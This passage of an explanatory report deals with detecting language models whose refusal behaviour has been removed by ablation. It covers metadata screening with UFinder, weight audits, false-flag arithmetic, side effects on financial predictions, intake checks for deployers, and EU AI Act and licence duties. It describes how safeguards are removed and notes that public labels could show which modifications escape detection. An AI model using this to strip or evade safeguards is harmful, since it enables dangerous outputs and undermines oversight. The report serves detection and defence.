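Safety behaviour reduced the usefulness of responses more in most of the other languages than in English. On two of the three prompt sets, differences in refusal rates explained little of this gap, which came mainly from less informative answers. The comparison assumes that ablation changes little besides safety behaviour, so Yoon and colleagues also checked the models' performance on ordinary tasks and repeated the safety training from scratch on matched checkpoints.

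Many users object to refusals because models also refuse harmless requests. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the software turns a model into "an answering machine". Arditi, whose research made ablation possible, said he felt "a bit torn" about whether hubs should allow models with refusals removed.

All of these uses remain possible if a hub labels the modification. A reliable label would help security teams and researchers who are looking for an ablated model, as well as companies that want to avoid ablated models.

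### Screening by metadata

A hub can screen models without opening their weights by checking their metadata, which includes descriptions, tags and declared parent models. Lin and colleagues estimated that installing a model for testing takes at least ten minutes. At that rate, installing the roughly 700,000 language models on Hugging Face in June 2024 would have taken one machine more than 13 years of continuous work.

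Keyword searches miss models whose pages don't use the expected words, so Lin and colleagues built UFinder, which also uses the links between models and datasets. One of their examples is a fine-tuned Mistral model whose page does not mention missing safeguards but lists a training dataset known to contain harmful content. That link suggests the model is uncensored, and in a test the model answered 93% of harmful prompts without a refusal phrase.

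UFinder represents 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets as points in a graph, each linked to whatever it was derived from. A language model converts the text on each page into a vector. A neural network then updates the vector of each point v using those of its neighbours:

$$h'_v = \sum_{u \in N(v)} \alpha_{vu} \, W h_u$$

Here N(v) is the set of neighbours, $h_u$ is the vector of neighbour u, W is a learned matrix, and $\alpha_{vu}$ is the learned weight for neighbour u. For simplicity, suppose each vector is a single number, 1 for an uncensored neighbour and 0 for an ordinary one. A model with an uncensored parent weighted 0.8 and an ordinary dataset weighted 0.2 would then score 0.8. The network learned its weights from 2,436 models and 171 datasets with known labels.

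Lin and colleagues tested three methods on the labelled models. Precision is the share of flagged models that were uncensored, and recall is the share of uncensored models that the method flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for keywords | 82.6% | 74.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B reading the metadata | 88.3% | 85.4% |
| UFinder | 98.9% | 98.9% |

These results probably overstate how well UFinder would work on a model whose maker wants to hide the removal. The labels came from metadata, with the uncensored examples being models that a directory or their own pages described as uncensored. The others were mostly official releases whose descriptions mentioned safety training, so UFinder may have learned partly to tell hobbyists' pages from companies' pages. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that misleading or missing metadata limits the method. UFinder missed one model with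 "uncensored" in its name because the page had neither a description nor any links, and it wrongly flagged Meta's Llama-3.2-1B because of a disclaimer about unpredictable output.

The researchers also put 55 harmful prompts to each of 84 models labelled uncensored and 22 labelled safety-trained. The uncensored models answered 69% of the prompts on average, compared with 23% for the safety-trained models, so the labels correspond to a real difference in behaviour.

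UFinder looks for models that lack safeguards, whether or not anyone removed them. The most downloaded model on its list, Mistral-7B-v0.1, has about 20 million downloads and is an original release that never had safeguards. A comparison of weights would immediately show that this model is unmodified, because it would be compared with itself.

Metadata can suggest which original model to compare with, and the comparison can confirm or reject what the metadata implies. Metadata can also reduce the number of audits needed. About three quarters of the models that UFinder identified were quantised copies of other uncensored models, so a hub could audit the parent once and apply the result to its copies, after checking that they came from it.

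### How many flags would be correct

Even an accurate audit will produce mostly false alarms if few uploads have had their refusals removed. Let p be the share of uploads with refusals removed, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{dp}{dp + f(1-p)}$$

Hurtado's combined score had a held-out detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 11%. The example below applies those rates to 10,000 uploads, using two illustrative shares of modified models that are not estimates for any hub.

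| Uploads with refusals removed | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 1,089 | 8% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 990 | 48% |

In the first row, a hub that deleted every flagged model would delete 12 intact models for each modified one. The share of correct flags is also sensitive to the false-positive rate. In that row, the share would be 23% if the rate were 3% and 4% if the rate were 22%, which are the ends of Hurtado's confidence interval.

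The same arithmetic applies to checks that use metadata. Half of the models in UFinder's test were uncensored, and its results imply a false-positive rate of about 1%. If only 1% of uploads were uncensored, roughly half of UFinder's flags would be wrong.

False alarms also make it hard to measure how common removal is. Suppose a hub audits 1,000 random uploads, of which 1% have had their refusals removed. It should expect about 118 flags, or 110 if none had. Chance could easily change the count by 20, so the hub could not tell a rate of zero from a rate of 3% without following up the flags.

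A second test helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a behavioural test catches 95% of the modified models that the audit flagged and wrongly fails 5% of the intact ones. In the first row of the table, about 86 modified models and 54 intact ones would fail both tests, so the share of flagged models that are modified would rise from 8% to 61%. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because some original models rarely refuse and would fail the behavioural test too. The reviewer should therefore compare the candidate's refusals with those of its original.

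A hub could also start with models whose metadata looks suspicious, which moves it closer to the second row. This would miss modified models with innocuous pages, so the hub should also audit a random sample of the remaining uploads.

### What a hub can do with a flag

A flag should lead to a review or a label, not to automatic deletion. Most flags could be wrong, and even a correct one shows only that someone removed refusals. Hugging Face's policy does not seem to prohibit that. Deleting a model from one site also has a limited effect. Lin and colleagues found that 3,826 of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face, about a third, were also available on at least one of five other platforms.

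A reviewer can look beyond the weights for evidence of a model's purpose. GitHub's *Synthetic media and AI tools* states that, when judging an AI tool, GitHub may consider how the project is configured and marketed, what its documentation contains, which sites it links to and what support its maintainers offer. Two models with identical weights could reasonably get different decisions if one model's page describes it as a research control and the other's advertises it for creating ransomware.

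If its community flags a model as high risk, Hugging Face considers making the model less visible in feeds and trending lists, asking the owner to make it private, restricting who can download it, or disabling access altogether. A hub could lower a model's visibility during a review and disable access only if the model breaks a specific rule.

Labels based on technical checks have a precedent. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, notes that Protect AI scans models on Hugging Face for malicious code and that users can see the results before downloading. A similar label for refusals could name the original model and its revision, give E1 and ρ, and state whether a behavioural test gave the same result. "Weights consistent with removed refusals" would be more accurate than "unsafe", because some original models answer harmful requests as readily as modified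 ones. The uploader should be able to see the evidence and dispute it, for instance by showing that the hub compared the model with the wrong original.

Messenger is also concerned that organisations could use AMS to enforce overly restrictive policies, and advises against using its separation scores as a hard gate. Public labels also let anyone see which modifications escape detection and copy them. A hub could reduce that risk by publishing the result but keeping some of its test prompts private.

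Routine checks of uploads would be a change for Hugging Face, whose moderators relied on user reports when Lin and colleagues studied the site. At AMS's reported speed of 10 to 40 seconds per model, scanning 10,000 uploads would take 28 to 111 hours on one data-centre GPU. The combined score is more accurate but takes longer. Reviewing more than a thousand flags would probably cost more than running either check, so computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

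### Side effects of ablation

Another reason for deployers to check whether a model has been ablated is that ablation can change decisions unrelated to refusal. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this with 21,600 predictions about share prices. Two original models, a Gemma 4 and a Qwen3, and an ablated copy of each predicted whether the share prices of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall over 18 weeks. Every model received the same briefing material and made each prediction five times. None refused, so any difference between an original and its copy was a side effect.

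| Change after ablation | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise | +12.2 percentage points | +7.4 percentage points |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the model's criticism of its own decision | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |

Both ablated copies were more optimistic than their originals. The 95% confidence intervals for the increase were 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen, and the effect appeared among both large and medium-sized companies. Fafuła had preregistered this prediction. Of the two other preregistered predictions, one failed, and Fafuła treated the other as exploratory because its word list was not fixed before the data came in.

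The ablated copies were not better at predicting. The ablated Gemma seemed to make more money because the market rose during most of the test, and it did worse than its original in the weeks when the market fell. The models also had not simply become worse at following instructions, since the ablated Qwen did as well as its original on every instruction-following check.

The study can't show that removing the refusal direction in particular causes optimism, because it did not include a copy edited along a random direction. That copy would have shown whether any edit of this kind has a similar effect. Both ablated copies also came from one maker, so the result may depend on that maker's procedure. Still, a deployer who chooses an ablated copy should not assume that it will behave like the original on ordinary tasks. The longer answers also matter for research, because language models that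 judge answers often favour longer ones, which could inflate the effect that Yoon and colleagues measured.

### An intake sequence for deployers

A deployer should first establish exactly which files it is examining. A repository's owner can replace its files at any time, and if the owner deletes or renames the account, someone else may be able to register the old name and publish a different model there. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, warned about reused names in 2025 and recommended pinning, which means requesting a specific revision of the repository instead of its current contents. The deployer should then download the files once, record their hashes and keep its own copy. Pinning prevents unnoticed changes later but doesn't show that the chosen revision is trustworthy.

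The hashes should cover every file, not just the weights. Fafuła compared hashes of all the files in each model and found that the ablated Gemma came with an outdated chat template, the file that arranges a conversation into the format the model expects. The outdated template garbled the system prompt, so Fafuła discarded that copy's results and collected them again with the original's template. An earlier pilot had failed because the two models had been quantised with different software, and its main finding did not hold in a fair comparison. In both cases, a deployer could have blamed the ablation for problems it had not caused.

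Opening a file can also run malicious code, so a deployer should open unfamiliar files in an isolated environment. The intrusion at Hugging Face began with a dataset that exploited two ways of running code during processing. Scanning for malicious code helps, but it doesn't show whether a model's refusal behaviour has been removed.

Unless all the files match the developer's signed hashes, the deployer should next compare the model with the original. AMS is a quick first check, though it needs a GPU with at least 24 gigabytes of memory for a model of 7 to 8 billion weights. It returns a different code for each outcome, so an automated pipeline can stop a model that fails. Messenger supplies stored baselines for popular models, so a deployer can often run Tier 2 without downloading the original. A deployer who has the original's weights can add E1, ρ and the opposite-alignment test.

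Messenger advises against relying on AMS alone. In the recommended procedure, the deployer blocks a model rated "critical" in Tier 1 or sends it to a reviewer, and marks a model that fails Tier 2 as possibly modified. A model that passes both tiers still needs behavioural tests, because models like DarkIdol passed both.

Behavioural tests take longer. Messenger puts a standard automated test of more than 1,000 prompts at 30 to 60 minutes per model, and manual testing at hours or days. The deployer should test the model as it will actually run, with the same quantisation, chat template and system prompt, and should run the original model on the same prompts, some of which should be unpublished. Fafuła's results suggest also testing a sample of the decisions the model will make once deployed, even if none is likely to provoke a refusal. A lender, for example, could give both models the same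 invented loan applications and compare how often each recommends approval.

The last protection is a separate filter that checks the model's inputs and outputs. Lin and colleagues recommend guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard. Ablating the model does not change the filter's weights, so the filter still works even if the audit missed a removal. But it protects only the deployer's own service, since anyone else who downloads the model can run it without a filter. Filters also make mistakes like those that blocked Hugging Face's staff, so a security team may need different settings from a public chatbot.

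A deployer may deliberately choose a model without refusals. The same sequence of checks still applies, because the deployer needs to know which modification it is getting and what else has changed. It should repeat the checks whenever it adopts a new revision. Messenger also suggests scanning deployed models periodically, in case an insider has altered the weights.

### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, and someone who modifies a model can become a provider. As an indicative rule, guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 treat the modifier as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

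Ablation is nowhere near that threshold. Processing a prompt takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and training takes about six. Finding a refusal direction from 256 prompts of 50 tokens each means processing 12,800 tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion. The ratio is

$$\frac{2 \times 12{,}800}{6 \times 15 \times 10^{12}} \approx 3 \times 10^{-10}$$

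Choosing the best direction and editing the weights add to the total, but the computation would have to grow about a billionfold to reach the one-third threshold. Most uncensored fine-tunes would also fall far below it. Computing power is therefore a poor measure of how much a modification affects safety, at least for this kind of change. Other duties under the Act depend on what a system does, so a company that uses an ablated model to screen job applicants could still have obligations.

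Licences can be stricter than the Act. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers many Qwen models, lets people modify a model but requires a notice in the files they changed. Meta's acceptable-use policy for Llama 3.3 prohibits intentionally removing safety measures, so publishing an ablated copy would probably breach it. Compliance seems patchy. Lin and colleagues found that 25 of the 98 uncensored models behind the web applications they studied had licences that prohibited commercial use, and that 25 of the 52 applications used such models commercially anyway.

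An audit could help a developer enforce terms like Meta's. The developer would need to show that the copy came from its model and that someone had removed a safety measure. A small difference between the two models' weights supports the first point, and a cancelled refusal direction together with a drop in refusals supports the second. The audit would not identify who made the change, because the uploader may have got the copy from someone else.
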